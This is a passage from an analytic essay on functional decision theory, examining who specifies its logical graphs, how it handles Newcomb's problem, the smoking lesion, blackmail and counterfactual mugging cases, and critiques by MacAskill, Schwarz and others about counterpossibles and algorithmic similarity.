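|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Arrow to the prediction: takes one box | No arrow: takes both |
| Smoking lesion | No arrow to the cancer: smokes | Arrow: refrains |
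| Transparent Newcomb | Arrow to the prediction: takes one box | No arrow: takes both |
| XOR blackmail | No arrow to the termites: refuses | Arrow: pays |
| Mechanical blackmail | Arrow to the blackmailer's decision: refuses | No arrow: pays |

### Who draws the arrows

Yudkowsky and Soares say that they construct distributions and graphs for each problem and feed them into the equations. Fiona does not work out any of these graphs herself. For Newcomb's problem, they write out the probabilities in full and draw the graph. For the smoking lesion, they add a second set of goals, which the original story does not spell out, and remove the arrow to the cancer. For the two blackmail problems, they draw the graphs and say only that they define P "in the obvious way".

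Fiona applies equation (4) after the graph is drawn, and none of its steps adds or removes an arrow. If somebody gave her the renamed Newcomb graph for the smoking lesion problem, she would follow the same steps and refrain from smoking, and nothing in the equation would show that she had the wrong graph.

Yudkowsky and Soares openly say that FDT needs the graph as an input, so their examples show only that FDT does well when somebody with good judgement has drawn the graph. Their main argument for FDT is that Fiona ends up richer than Eve and Carl. But if her graph were missing one arrow, she would do no better than Carl in Newcomb's problem, and if it had one arrow too many, she would pay up like Eve in XOR blackmail.

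Later work has also depended on graphs drawn by hand. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) simulated populations in which agents who earned more had more offspring. Topper drew the graphs for the smoking problem, Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma (the general form of the twins' choice to cooperate or defect). He agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares that finding the dependencies such graphs represent in data is the main open problem for FDT. The smoking graph has a single function node instead of two, and the agent still smokes.

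In one of the simulations, pairs of agents played a prisoner's dilemma after each received a signal about the other's type that was correct 90% of the time. Each agent got 7 points if both cooperated and 4 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator 1. In the first generation, FDT agents could expect 6.8 points a game, CDT agents 6.1, and agents who always cooperated 3.1. FDT agents went on to dominate the population. But Topper had built in the assumption that two FDT agents who receive the same signal will act alike. The simulation therefore measures how much agents gain from knowing about a dependence, but doesn't show how they could discover it.

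Topper also had to decide which FDT agents to treat as computing the same thing, and chose those with the same signal rather than those with the same beliefs. This has an odd result when the whole population follows FDT. Each agent is certain that the other player follows FDT, whatever the signal, yet they cooperate on one signal and defect on the others. Because a tenth of the signals are wrong, they average 6.7 points a game, when they could get 7 by always cooperating. Topper acknowledges that agents who reach the same beliefs by different routes ought to make the same decision, but considers this beyond the scope of a simple model.

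## The case for taking the graph as given

Defenders of FDT accept that somebody has to specify the graph, but deny that this counts against the theory. EDT, CDT and FDT all take a probability distribution P as an input, and none includes a method for arriving at it. Few people would call expected utility theory empty because it doesn't explain how to estimate the chance of rain. On this view, a decision theory turns a description of a situation into a choice, and supplying the description is a separate task.

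### The graph as part of the problem

If describing the situation is a separate job, the graph could be part of the decision problem, like the payoffs. An anonymous correspondent suggested something close to this in an exchange with Soares, *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported the work on FDT, published the exchange. The correspondent thought that people had failed to describe problems with reliable predictors precisely enough, not that the established decision theories were wrong. On this view, once the description makes clear that the agent is choosing between outputs of her algorithm, the standard methods of game theory should give the right answer.

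*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) also treats the dependence as part of the problem's description. It assumes that Newcomb's predictor accurately models the agent's decision procedure, and one-boxing follows from that assumption.

Soares rejected his correspondent's reading and replied that FDT and game theory disagree about the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Game theorists recommend defection to players who know each other to be rational. Soares thinks they do so because "rational" here amounts to following CDT. Two players who know that they both follow FDT will cooperate. But if the game's description doesn't include the dependence between the players, they need some way to recognize it for themselves.

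Soares admitted that nobody yet knows how to do this in general, but said that "we do know how to do it in many simple cases". Levinstein and Soares likewise admit that a full version of FDT would need theories of impossible conditionals and algorithmic similarity that don't yet exist. They think one can assess the classic problems without either theory, because any acceptable account will imply that all instances of the same function change together. Anyone who accepts this principle can work out what the twins should do.

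XOR blackmail needs little more. As Soares explained to his correspondent, the agent's choice determines which two of the four combinations of letter or no letter with termites or no termites are possible. Under the predictor's rule, if she would refuse to pay, the letter comes exactly when there are termites, and if she would pay, it comes exactly when there are none. The only other judgement she needs is the ordinary one that her choice does not affect the chance of termites.

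The graph is harder to settle in other cases, such as a problem from the philosopher Andy Egan in which an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like to live in a world without them, but she is confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and she would much rather live among psychopaths than die. Levinstein and Soares admit that there are several ways to model this. They prefer to treat psychopathy as partly a matter of what one would do in various circumstances. The arrow then runs from the agent's function to her psychopathy, and she doesn't press the button. If psychopathy is instead a fixed condition that influences her choices, her output doesn't affect whether she is a psychopath, and she should press the button if she is confident enough that she isn't one.

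The principle about copies does not help choose between these graphs. A defender can still say that Egan's story is ambiguous and that FDT will give an answer once somebody clarifies what psychopathy is. That seems a fair reply here, but it would not help with a case that is unclear even though all the ordinary facts are known.

### Imagining what cannot happen

Yudkowsky and Soares describe the difficulty of reasoning about impossible outputs as "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about whether the twin prime conjecture is false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. (The conjecture, then unproved, says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2.) An FDT agent's task may also be easier than working out what would follow from any mathematical falsehood, because she only needs to know such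 things as how a predictor's forecast would change if her algorithm had a different output. Since people already manage this fairly well, they conclude that reasonable heuristics exist, even if nobody can yet describe them satisfactorily.

The comparison with mathematicians works best while the agent is undecided. A mathematician who asks what would follow if a conjecture were false doesn't know whether it is. But Fiona is almost certain she will take one box, and still has to work out what would follow if her function yielded "two boxes". Mathematicians who suppose something they expect to be false are usually looking for a proof by contradiction. Schwarz observes that they then accept everything that follows, including contradictions. If Fiona reasoned like this, she would conclude that box B would be both full and empty.

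Hypotheticals are only scratch work, so an agent can use an impossible one without believing anything false. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that CDT agents also rely on hypotheticals they know will not come true, and give the example of Death in Damascus. Death tells an agent that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has perfectly predicted which city she will be in and has already written it down as the place he will look. She can stay in Damascus or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo, and she values survival at $1,000,000. Since she will die either way, she should stay and save the $1,000, as the FDT agent Fiona does.

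Carl treats Death's location as independent of his choice. If he expects to stay in Damascus, Aleppo looks safer, and if he expects to flee, Damascus does. On Joyce's version of CDT, his beliefs settle at a 50.05% chance that he will stay, where both options seem to be worth $499,500. Suppose somebody offers him, for $1, a truly random coin that Death cannot predict. Using it to choose a city would raise his chance of survival from zero to 50%. But by Carl's calculation, tossing the coin is also worth $499,500, minus the $1. He declines, even though he knows he will die without the coin, because he evaluates his options using hypotheticals in which he might escape.

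In the exchange that MIRI published, Soares argues that a deterministic program may compare many actions but will perform only one, and that the others are inconsistent with a full description of the program and its surroundings. He concludes that every such program has to consider impossibilities, and that CDT and FDT disagree about which ones. Yudkowsky and Soares add that any principled objection to an agent's "controlling" the output of a mathematical function would apply equally to a deterministic CDT agent's control over her own body.

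Schwarz denies that CDT involves impossible suppositions. When he considers what would happen if someone took one box, he imagines that her decision function also outputs "one box", not that her action differs from its output. He says that Lewis's, Joyce's and Brian Skyrms's versions of CDT certainly do not require anything impossible, and that Pearl's plausibly does not either.

Schwarz seems to be right that FDT's hypotheticals differ from those of causal decision theory. A deterministic agent who takes two boxes would have taken one if her brain or her past had been different. Her taking one box is inconsistent with the actual facts, but a causal decision theorist can give up one of those facts and still have a coherent scenario. The output of a given function on a given input does not depend on any fact that could have been otherwise. To imagine a different output, an FDT agent has to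 suppose that some mathematical truths are false, and she needs to know how much mathematics to give up. Death in Damascus is evidence that coherent hypotheticals can mislead an agent, but it does not help her construct an incoherent one.

### Game trees

Among other objections, the philosopher William MacAskill argued in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that FDT has no definite implications without an account of logical dependence. Abram Demski, who counts himself a supporter of FDT, replied in the comments that he understood FDT as an umbrella term for the decision theories developed around MIRI, and its vagueness as partly deliberate. He recommended looking at UDT instead, which he considered well defined for any problem that can be written as a single-player game tree.

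A game tree branches wherever chance or the player makes a move, and every path through it ends in a payoff. If the player cannot tell some points in the tree apart, whoever draws the tree groups them into an information set. A strategy assigns one action to each information set, so the player takes the same action at every point in the set. UDT selects the strategy with the highest expected payoff, calculated from the start of the tree.

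In a problem known as counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she works out whether the agent would have paid, and gives her $10,000 if so. Suppose that she does this by simulating the agent being asked for the money, and that the simulated agent sees exactly what the real one would see. The real and simulated requests then belong to the same information set, so there are only two strategies:

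pay: ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

refuse: $0

UDT recommends paying. The tree contains a path for each strategy, so the calculation only involves following the paths and adding up the payoffs, without supposing that a function has an output it doesn't have.

But if the agent could tell whether she was in the simulation, the two requests would belong to different information sets. She could then pay when simulated and refuse when real, for an expected $5,000. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), an essay defending a variant of FDT, reaches a similar result for Newcomb's problem, where an agent who can detect the simulation should take one box inside it and both boxes in reality. Like the arrows in a logical graph, information sets therefore determine which choices change together, and someone has to stipulate them.

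Demski also used information sets to answer MacAskill's worry that an agent who maximizes expected utility by her prior beliefs would ignore what she later learns. Suppose she expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but discovers that she prefers hummus. Finding that she prefers avocado and finding that she prefers hummus are different information sets, so her strategy can assign a different sandwich to each. The best strategy by her prior is to choose whichever she turns out to prefer.

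Information sets have an advantage over logical arrows because there is a fairly clear criterion for drawing them, which is what the player can tell apart. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* uses this criterion to compare counterfactual mugging to waking up in one of two identical rooms after a coin toss. A box in the room contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. An agent who doesn't know how the coin landed should take the box, because it is worth $4,950 on average. According to the essay, an agent whose predictor uses a simulation is in the same position, because she may be the simulation.

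One commenter asked what would happen if the predictor deduced the agent's choice by analysing her brain rather than simulating her. The argument from indistinguishable situations would not apply, because there would be no simulated agent she could be. Yet the commenter thought that FDT would give the same recommendation, and FDT's treatment of accurate predictors supports this. To get that recommendation from a game tree, the modeller would have to represent the predictor's deduction as one of the agent's own choices and put it in the same information set as her real choice. The criterion for grouping them would be whether the deduction depends on her decision function, rather than whether she can tell the two situations apart.

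Demski acknowledged that his example leaves out games with several players and uncertainty about logical facts. The twins, for example, are two players, and a single-player tree covers them only if the modeller treats them as one. He said that the FDT paper had deliberately focused on the difficult logical cases. Game trees show that a theory in the same family can be exact when the modeller has already settled which choices are linked, but FDT doesn't need a graph for those cases.

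### The comparison with causal graphs

MacAskill had called FDT a "promissory note". Demski's other main reply, which follows Yudkowsky's 2010 paper, was that CDT is equally incomplete because it also takes the causal structure of a problem as given without explaining how to learn it. Yudkowsky and Soares draw the same parallel when they introduce the logical graph.

The equations of functional and causal decision theory both require a graph, and neither theory produces one. But unlike a functional decision theorist, a causal decision theorist can use Pearl's methods to narrow down the possible graphs, because rival causal graphs imply different results when somebody intervenes, for example by pouring water on a pavement.

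Rival logical graphs can differ without predicting different observations. Suppose that one calculator adds 6288 and 1048, and a second adds them in the opposite order. One graph implies that if the first sum were 7337, the second calculator would also show 7337, and another graph implies that it would not. Both imply that every working calculator will in fact show 7336, so no observation can favour one graph over the other.

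Demski questioned whether causal structure is easier to learn than logical structure. He imagined a robot playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself, which always makes the same move as the robot. The robot might find it easier to infer that it controls the copy than to discover that the two are running on separate computers and have no causal influence on each other. More generally, he suspected that applying standard methods for learning causes to logical uncertainty would tend to produce logical arrows by accident, though he did not regard this as a principled foundation.

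The robot does have evidence that both machines compute the same function, because over many rounds its decision function receives many different inputs and the copy's output matches every time. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* proposes a decision theory based on evidence of this kind. The agent first calculates what CDT recommends. She then looks for processes in the world that match her own decision process, allowing for differences in how they label inputs and outputs. She can compare their code, try to find inputs on which they diverge, or test a predictor's record with randomized trials. For each likely match, she calculates how well she would do if her choice also set the other process's output, accounting for the probability that the match is not genuine. She departs from CDT's recommendation only if this calculation gives a better result.

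In Newcomb's problem, suppose the agent expects box B to be empty unless the predictor's process matches hers. If the probability of a match is m, and a matching predictor makes no mistakes, taking one box is worth m × $1,000,000. This is more than the $1,000 she would get by following CDT whenever m is above 0.1%, so she needs only a little evidence that the predictor tracks her decision process.

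The essay concedes that FDT's critics are right about the published formulation, which relies on counterpossibles and an undefined notion of when two algorithms are the same, but maintains that the underlying idea is sound. It proposes a practical way for an agent to look for copies and simulations of herself. The proposal still assumes, as Levinstein and Soares do, that she should treat her choice as setting the output of any process that matches hers. If she finds no match, she uses CDT, so the proposal does not specify how her output bears on functions that are related but not identical to hers.

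Demski considered the difficulty of defining logical counterfactuals so serious that it would seem damning to FDT if another approach could avoid it, but he thought none could. An EDT agent who can prove what she will do has trouble conditioning on doing anything else. He argued that CDT faces the difficulty too, because physics is mathematics and so physical counterfactuals must ultimately be mathematical ones. Another commenter replied that mathematical models of physical systems already have well-defined causal counterfactuals, because one can change the state of the system at some moment and calculate what happens next. Demski agreed and withdrew the argument. Unless there is a better argument that CDT faces the same difficulty, the problem counts against FDT by Demski's own standard.

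### A subjective graph

Demski also suggested that the graph might not need to match any objective fact. Many Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, accept that the facts do not fully determine the probability distribution for a decision problem. An agent's views about what depends on her function could be subjective in the same way. A commenter on the 2025 essay likewise placed subjunctive dependence "in the map, and not the territory". This view fits Levinstein and Soares's description of the graph as a record of the agent's views, and it would remove the need for a test of the graph's accuracy.

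But evidence constrains subjective probabilities more than it could constrain subjective logical graphs. Two people who start with different opinions about how often it rains will usually come closer to agreement as they watch the weather. No amount of watching calculators, though, would give either of them a reason to change her mind in a disagreement about what the second calculator would show if the first sum were 7337.

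A subjective graph would also weaken FDT's recommendations. If the graph is a matter of opinion, an agent who draws no arrow to the prediction in Newcomb's problem and so takes both boxes has applied FDT correctly. Yudkowsky and Soares could then recommend one-boxing only to people who already think the prediction depends on their choice. Demski himself allowed that "greater indeterminacy is still worse", even for someone who is used to it in probabilities.

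## The case that FDT has no definite content without the graph

MacAskill gave three arguments in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* for doubting that anybody can tell which arrows belong in the logical graph, even for the problems that motivated FDT. The arguments rest on different claims about predictors and algorithms, so each needs its own reply.

### Predictors who know very little

The predictor in Newcomb's problem only has to do slightly better than chance, which she could manage without knowing much about the agent. In MacAskill's example, Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and the predictor goes by nationality. She might instead go by the agent's past behaviour, or paint a transparent box green because she knows that green is his favourite colour and that he will struggle not to pick it up.

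None of these predictors runs the agent's algorithm or builds a model of it. FDT ignores mere correlations, such as the one between smoking and cancer in the smoking lesion problem, so an FDT agent should presumably take both boxes. MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting people are like this. If so, FDT recommends two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, although the intuition in favour of one-boxing was a major reason for wanting such a theory.

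A defender could say that the predictor need only run a similar algorithm, but a predictor who knows only that the agent is Scottish isn't doing that either. The defender could also say that the prediction depends on the agent's function in some looser way. MacAskill replied that nobody can tell whether this is true without an account of dependence, which is why he called FDT a promissory note.

Demski, who had commented on a draft, suggested that FDT could accept two-boxing in these cases. FDT already recommends taking one box in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where EDT recommends taking both. There could also be problems where the agent's choice is evidence about the prediction, but the prediction doesn't depend on her function. MacAskill answered that FDT would then lose much of its initial motivation, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the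 predictor ran a simulation or used some other method.

For the nationality predictor, Demski's suggestion seems right. The main argument for one-boxing, that people who do it end up richer, fails here. A Scot's choice doesn't change his nationality, so the predictor fills box B even if he takes both boxes, and he leaves with $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* calls this the best outcome. The method of prediction therefore affects what an agent can gain by one-boxing, which is a good reason for a decision theory to take it into account.

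A predictor who relies on past behaviour is harder to classify. The agent's earlier choices were also outputs of her decision function, but on different inputs. If her function yielded "two boxes" today, it would presumably also have yielded "two boxes" last week in a room with different wallpaper. It is much less clear whether it would also have led her to choose differently in an unrelated gamble, and the principle that all copies of a function change together doesn't settle this.

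Even the nationality predictor can be a difficult case. Demski imagined that 10% of Scots had read a particular fairy tale as children, and that the tale helps to explain the agent's own choice. If she chose differently, the other readers might too. Suppose the predictor goes by what most Scots do. If 55% of them take one box, including all the readers, then the readers' switching would lower the figure to 45% and reverse the prediction. If 80% take one box, the figure would fall only to 70% and the prediction would stay the same. So to work out whether the prediction depends on her function, the agent has to know how far a shared childhood story makes two people's functions vary together. The logical graph should contain this information, and MacAskill is right that FDT provides no way to obtain it.

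### From regularities to predictors

MacAskill also argued that no sharp line separates a predictor from a statistical regularity. In his first example, a physical condition, like the lesion, tends to make people take one box and also causes box B to contain money. Nobody makes a prediction, so FDT recommends taking both boxes. In his second, the condition works through an intermediary, who examines the agent, sees that the condition will make her take one box, and therefore fills box B. MacAskill presumed that FDT would now recommend one-boxing, and thought it arbitrary that an intermediary should matter so much.

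There are also many cases in between. The intermediary might only partly understand what he is doing, or the condition might become increasingly complicated until it resembled a predictor. At some point, FDT would have to switch from taking two boxes to taking one. MacAskill found it very implausible that a tiny physical change could have this effect.

An intermediary probably doesn't matter in the way MacAskill presumed. Under FDT, it matters whether the prediction would change with the agent's output, not whether a person makes the prediction. Someone who only checks for a gene would find the same gene whatever the agent's decision function returned. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a hostile essay that the blogger Bentham's Bulldog published in June 2026, assumes that FDT recommends two-boxing against a predictor who looks only at a gene. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors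 as game theory* agrees. MacAskill's intermediary does slightly more, because he infers the agent's choice from the condition. It is hard to say whether this amounts to modelling the agent's decision function, so the cases in between remain a problem.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* accepts that the recommendation switches, and adds that it can switch more than once. Its agent takes both boxes against the nationality predictor, and usually against a perceptive person who relies on gut instinct. She takes one box against a genuine simulator, but both if she can detect the simulation. Demski thought such switches were harmless, because under any theory that maximizes expected utility, a very small change can reverse the order of two actions worth 0.999 and 1.

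One can test Demski's point by letting the agent be uncertain about the graph. Let r now be the probability she gives to the prediction's depending on her function. If it does, the predictor is right 99% of the time, as in the usual calculation. If it doesn't, box B has some fixed chance c of being full, whatever she does. Her expected payoffs are

one box: r × $990,000 + (1 − r) × c × $1,000,000

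two boxes: r × $11,000 + (1 − r) × (c × $1,000,000 + $1,000)

The advantage of one-boxing is r × $980,000 − $1,000, whatever c is. She therefore takes one box if r is above 1,000/980,000, or about 0.001.

| Probability that the prediction depends on her function | Advantage of taking one box |
|---|---|
| 0 | −$1,000 |
| 0.1% | −$20 |
| 0.2% | $960 |
| 1% | $8,800 |
| 50% | $489,000 |
| 100% | $979,000 |

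The values vary smoothly, and the recommendation switches where the options are worth the same. If a small physical change in the predictor changes r only slightly, it can change the recommendation only when the two options are nearly equal in value.

But the low threshold causes a problem in the smoking lesion case, which has the same payoffs. An agent who thinks there is even a 1% chance that her cancer depends on her decision function should refrain from smoking. She should smoke, as Yudkowsky and Soares recommend, only if she is about 99.9% sure that the graph has no arrow from that function to her cancer.

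It is also unclear what r is a probability of. A causal decision theorist who doesn't know whether a gene affects her health can give each causal graph a probability, because one of the graphs is right. An FDT agent might know every physical detail of how MacAskill's half-comprehending intermediary works and still not know whether his forecast depends on her function. If there is a fact about this, r is her degree of belief in it. Otherwise r measures nothing, and she can get whichever recommendation she likes by choosing a suitable value.

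Even if we treat dependence as a matter of degree, somebody still has to specify how much a different output would change the chance of a full box. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff if that change is more than 0.1 percentage points.

### What counts as the same algorithm

To apply Levinstein and Soares's principle that all copies of a function change together, an agent has to know which physical processes are copies of hers. MacAskill's remaining argument is that there is no fact about which processes are copies.

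He compared an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that displays a minus sign where we would expect none, and no sign where we would expect one. If the sign means the same abroad as it does here, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then negates the answer, which is a different algorithm. But people there may write positive numbers with the sign and negative numbers without it, in which case the calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation.

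MacAskill thinks there are just two physical processes here, and no fact about which algorithm they run until somebody interprets their inputs and outputs. He applies the same reasoning to a predictor who simulates the agent. She should take one box if the simulation is interpreted as running her algorithm, and both if it is interpreted as running a different one.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* replies that the calculators are the same up to relabelling. A fixed rule, adding or removing the sign, turns one calculator's answers into the other's, and that is all an agent needs. The reply works for this example, and it doesn't require deciding whether the algorithms are the same. If 6288 + 1048 were 7337, the foreign calculator would display −7337, whether it negates the sum or writes it differently. Similarly, a predictor fills the box or leaves it empty in response to the marks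 her simulation produces, and those marks don't depend on how anyone else interprets them.

But relabelling can also make too many things count as the agent's algorithm. On most accounts of computation, a physical process runs an algorithm if some mapping links its physical states to the algorithm's states. MacAskill pointed out that, because many mappings are possible, a single process may run very many algorithms at once. Part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's function under one of these mappings. To imagine a different output, the agent would then have to imagine a different economy, and that difference would affect her choice between the boxes.

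This would be a serious problem if any mapping were acceptable. Suppose the agent's function returns "yes" on ten of twenty possible inputs and "no" on the other ten. Any unrelated process that also has twenty possible inputs, with ten leading to one result and ten to another, could be made to match it perfectly by somebody who knew all the results and paired up the inputs accordingly. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* defines two functions as equivalent if a reversible relabelling of inputs and outputs turns one into the other, so by this definition alone, the unrelated process would be equivalent to the agent's function.

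The essay therefore allows an agent to act on a mapping only if she can understand it and gain by using it, and nobody has proposed a plausible mapping of this kind between a brain and the US economy. This restriction is reasonable because somebody must already know what both processes do to pair up the twenty inputs, so an undecided agent learns nothing new from the pairing. If she instead chose the mapping in advance, and each result of an unrelated process were a coin toss, the chance that the process would match her function on all twenty inputs would be less than one in a million.

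A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's essay preferred a stricter test from the philosopher David Chalmers, who represents a computation as many interacting components. To run the computation, a physical system must have a separate part for each component, and the parts must be disposed to interact in the right way even in states that never occur. The commenter argued that the economy would pass this test only if it contained something like a full simulation of a human brain, and was willing to accept that the agent's choice would then make a difference to the economy.

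However, fewer predictors pass a stricter test. A predictor who forecasts the agent's choice by a shortcut has no parts that correspond to the parts of the agent's brain, yet FDT's defenders often want the forecast to depend on the agent's function. In *I want to review FDT; are my criticisms legitimate*, a discussion on LessWrong, one commenter thought that a decision theory should recognize when dissimilar algorithms are functionally equivalent, but Chalmers's test would treat them as different computations.

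Demski agreed that a satisfactory account of computation should not imply that physical processes run very many algorithms at once, and he considered this requirement one of the main obstacles to finding such an account. But he thought he needed facts about computation anyway, for example because whether an organism suffers seems to depend on what it computes. If MacAskill is right that there are no such facts, other theories besides FDT are in difficulty too. That is a reason to keep looking for an account, but it doesn't help an agent draw a graph in the meantime.

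### Functions that are similar but not identical

Even a perfect test for whether two functions are the same would not cover most of the people and machines that resemble the agent, and Bentham's Bulldog concentrates on these cases. If the agent's function had a different output, it is unclear whether the functions of her brother, or of an almost exact copy of her, would also have different outputs. The same applies to Newcomb's predictor, whose algorithm presumably tracks the agent's without being identical to it. The blogger thinks there is no fact about what the predictor's algorithm would output in the impossible case where the agent's had a different output, and concludes that FDT gives no recommendation in Newcomb's problem unless the predictor runs an exact simulation.

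An obvious repair is to use ordinary conditional probabilities. The agent would compare what she would expect if she learned that her function yields "one box" with what she would expect if she learned that it yields "two boxes". Bentham's Bulldog argues that this turns FDT into updateless EDT, which applies EDT to the agent's beliefs from before she observed anything. Suppose the predictor checks for a gene that matches people's choices 99% of the time. Learning that her function yields "one box" would make the agent 99% sure that the predictor had filled the box, so she would take one box. By the same reasoning, she would refrain from smoking in the lesion problem. FDT's defenders reject both recommendations.

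One could apply the conditional probabilities only to other algorithms, which would exclude genes and lesions. Bentham's Bulldog replies with a lesion that is harmless in itself, but a separate algorithm checks for it and, if it is present, damages the agent's health and makes her more likely to smoke. Her decision to smoke is now evidence about what an algorithm has done, so she would refrain, although her decision still has no effect on her health. FDT therefore needs a measure of how closely two algorithms are connected. The measure must ignore irrelevant similarities, such as making the same kind of jokes, and it can't just be the correlation between the algorithms' decisions. The blogger doubts that such a measure exists.

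The most promising answers in the comments appeal to proof. Quicksort and bubble sort put a list in order using very different steps, but a programmer can prove, without comparing their outputs, that they always produce the same list. One commenter added that a version of quicksort with a one-in-a-hundred chance of swapping two numbers at the end would still be very similar to bubble sort.

Another commenter applied the idea to the twins. The agent and her twin are programs, hers in a red room and her twin's in a blue one. She is written in C, and her twin is written in an invented language that is identical to C except that capital and small letters are swapped. She supposes that her program outputs "cooperate" and considers the computation that produces this output. Swapping "red" and "blue" throughout gives an equally valid computation, so the program would also cooperate in a blue room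 against a twin in a red one. Translating a program between the two languages never changes what it does, so her twin cooperates. The same steps show that if her program defects, her twin defects. Because her twin's choice matches hers in both cases, she cooperates.

This argument meets the blogger's challenge directly because it doesn't rely on correlations or vague resemblance. It also covers twins that observe different things or are written in different programming languages, which a requirement of strict identity would exclude. But it works only because these differences don't affect the twins' reasoning. The agent has no such symmetry with a brother who thinks differently, or with a predictor who uses rules of thumb.

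A critic in the comments pointed out that no general method can determine whether two programs compute the same function. FDT also has to handle algorithms that sometimes give different outputs and do not contain each other. The commenter who had brought up sorting agreed that this was a real problem but saw no reason to think it couldn't be solved.

Bentham's Bulldog also describes a less convincing paradox. Someone who has been psychologically identical to the agent until now defects against her. It seems that she should defect too. But then they are running the same algorithm, so she should cooperate, which would mean that they are running different algorithms, so she should defect. This reasoning goes in a circle only if her choice can change whether the two functions are the same, and it can't. If she cooperates on the same inputs on which the other person defects, their functions were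 already different. The case does show that a long history of similar behaviour doesn't establish that two people have the same function.

One supporter of FDT asked whether anybody had found a problem where the theory's supporters could not say what it recommends. A voter may find it hard to estimate how much her decision influences similar voters, but the supporter thought the rule was clearly that she should vote if the influence is large enough. On this view, the difficulty is an empirical one and does not come from the theory.

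Commenters quoted an example from the essay that tests this. A gene matches people's choices 99.9% of the time. One predictor checks for the gene. Another simulates the agent and is wrong about exactly those people whose choices don't match their gene, so she is also right 99.9% of the time and the two predictors always agree. Bentham's Bulldog thought FDT would recommend taking two boxes against the gene-checker and one box against the simulator.

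Several commenters replied that FDT recommends two boxes against both, because an agent with the two-boxing gene who took one box would be one of the people the simulator gets wrong. But this assumes that the simulator's mistakes would still correlate with the gene if the agent's function had a different output. One could instead hold fixed that the simulation runs her function correctly, in which case it would have predicted one box. Both assumptions fit all of the simulator's actual predictions. The commenters gave the same answer because they all made the first assumption, which FDT does not require.

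### Missing recommendations and mistaken ones

MacAskill and Bentham's Bulldog also object that FDT's recommendations are wrong. Their main example is Bomb, in which FDT recommends that an agent take a box she knows contains a lethal bomb. This objection can be consistent with denying that FDT makes any recommendations, because the predictor in Bomb simulates the agent and almost never errs, and Bentham's Bulldog makes an exception for algorithms whose outputs are perfectly correlated. MacAskill's claim that there is no fact about which algorithm a simulation runs is the vagueness argument that applies most directly to Bomb.

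Solving one problem would not solve the other. MacAskill thought "very major work" might produce a version of FDT that met his arguments about dependence, but he was sure that any version would still violate a constraint he considers basic: an agent who is certain what each option will bring should choose the best one. A philosopher who accepts FDT's recommendation in Bomb still has to work out what FDT recommends against a perceptive human predictor. Schwarz also separates the reasons FDT has struggled to gain traction in academic philosophy from his reasons for thinking it wrong.

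Bentham's Bulldog considers the vagueness much more serious than cases like Bomb, and thinks that the debate has neglected it.

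## Whether a mathematical falsehood can be supposed and given probabilities

Even if everyone agreed on which minds and machines compute the agent's function, the agent would still have to suppose that the function returns an output it does not return, and then judge how likely box B is to be full. In his 2018 referee report, Schwarz wrote that he knew of no good models for supposing impossible propositions. He worried that such a supposition might imply everything and that the resulting beliefs might not be probabilities. He also worried that nobody had explained which other facts to hold fixed.

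### When everything follows

The worry that everything would follow from a mathematical falsehood comes from proofs by contradiction. To prove that there is no largest prime, a mathematician supposes that there is one, multiplies all the primes together, adds 1, and derives a larger prime. An FDT agent who drew consequences from a false supposition as freely as this could derive any claim about box B.

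Fiona's function outputs "one box" in Newcomb's problem. If 1 stands for that output and 2 for "two boxes", the function's definition and arithmetic together imply that the output is 1. If she supposes that it is 2, then 1 = 2, and subtracting 1 from both sides gives 0 = 1. Multiplying by 1,000,000 gives 0 = 1,000,000, so an empty box contains $1,000,000. Schwarz adds that the box would also contain a round square.

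In *Counterpossibles*, Williamson (2015) defends the orthodox view that all counterpossibles are true, or at least not false. If that is right, they would be useless for comparing options. He thinks some of them look false only because people assess conditionals with a fallible rule of thumb.

But mathematicians do not always draw every consequence. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, give the example of Fermat's last theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In 1993, a mathematician asked what would follow if the theorem were false would have said that certain unusual curves, non-modular elliptic curves, would exist. After the theorem was proved, she could just as correctly have answered that 1 would equal 2. Garrabrant and colleagues find the first answer more reasonable, and most people would agree.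 But to give it, a reasoner has to stop drawing consequences at some point, and Garrabrant and colleagues know of no satisfactory account of where.

In equation (4), the graph G determines which other values change with the false output. The do operator doesn't derive anything from that output, so if G has no arrow from it to the value of 0 + 1, that value stays the same. The contradiction can arise only when somebody tries to construct G by working out what follows from the false output.

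### Coherence and Joyce's theorem

Schwarz also doubted that beliefs revised by an impossible supposition would still obey the laws of probability. Let H be the false statement that Fiona's function yields "two boxes", and let P_H be her beliefs when she supposes H, so that P_H(H) = 1. Let E be the elementary facts of arithmetic together with the definition of her function. Presumably she should stay certain of E, because she could not calculate anything if she were no longer sure whether 0 = 1. But E implies that H is false, and a statement can't be more probable than something it implies. Therefore

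P_H(E) ≤ P_H(not-H) = 1 − P_H(H) = 0.

She must either give up elementary arithmetic or have beliefs that are not probabilities. The second option would undermine her expected utilities, which are averages weighted by probabilities.

It would also undermine an argument for the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that Joyce's theorem about expected utility applies to FDT as well as to CDT. If so, the theorem gives a reason to maximize expected utility that doesn't rest on intuitions about Newcomb's problem. Their argument relies on the fact that Joyce left open what an agent should think would happen if she took each action.

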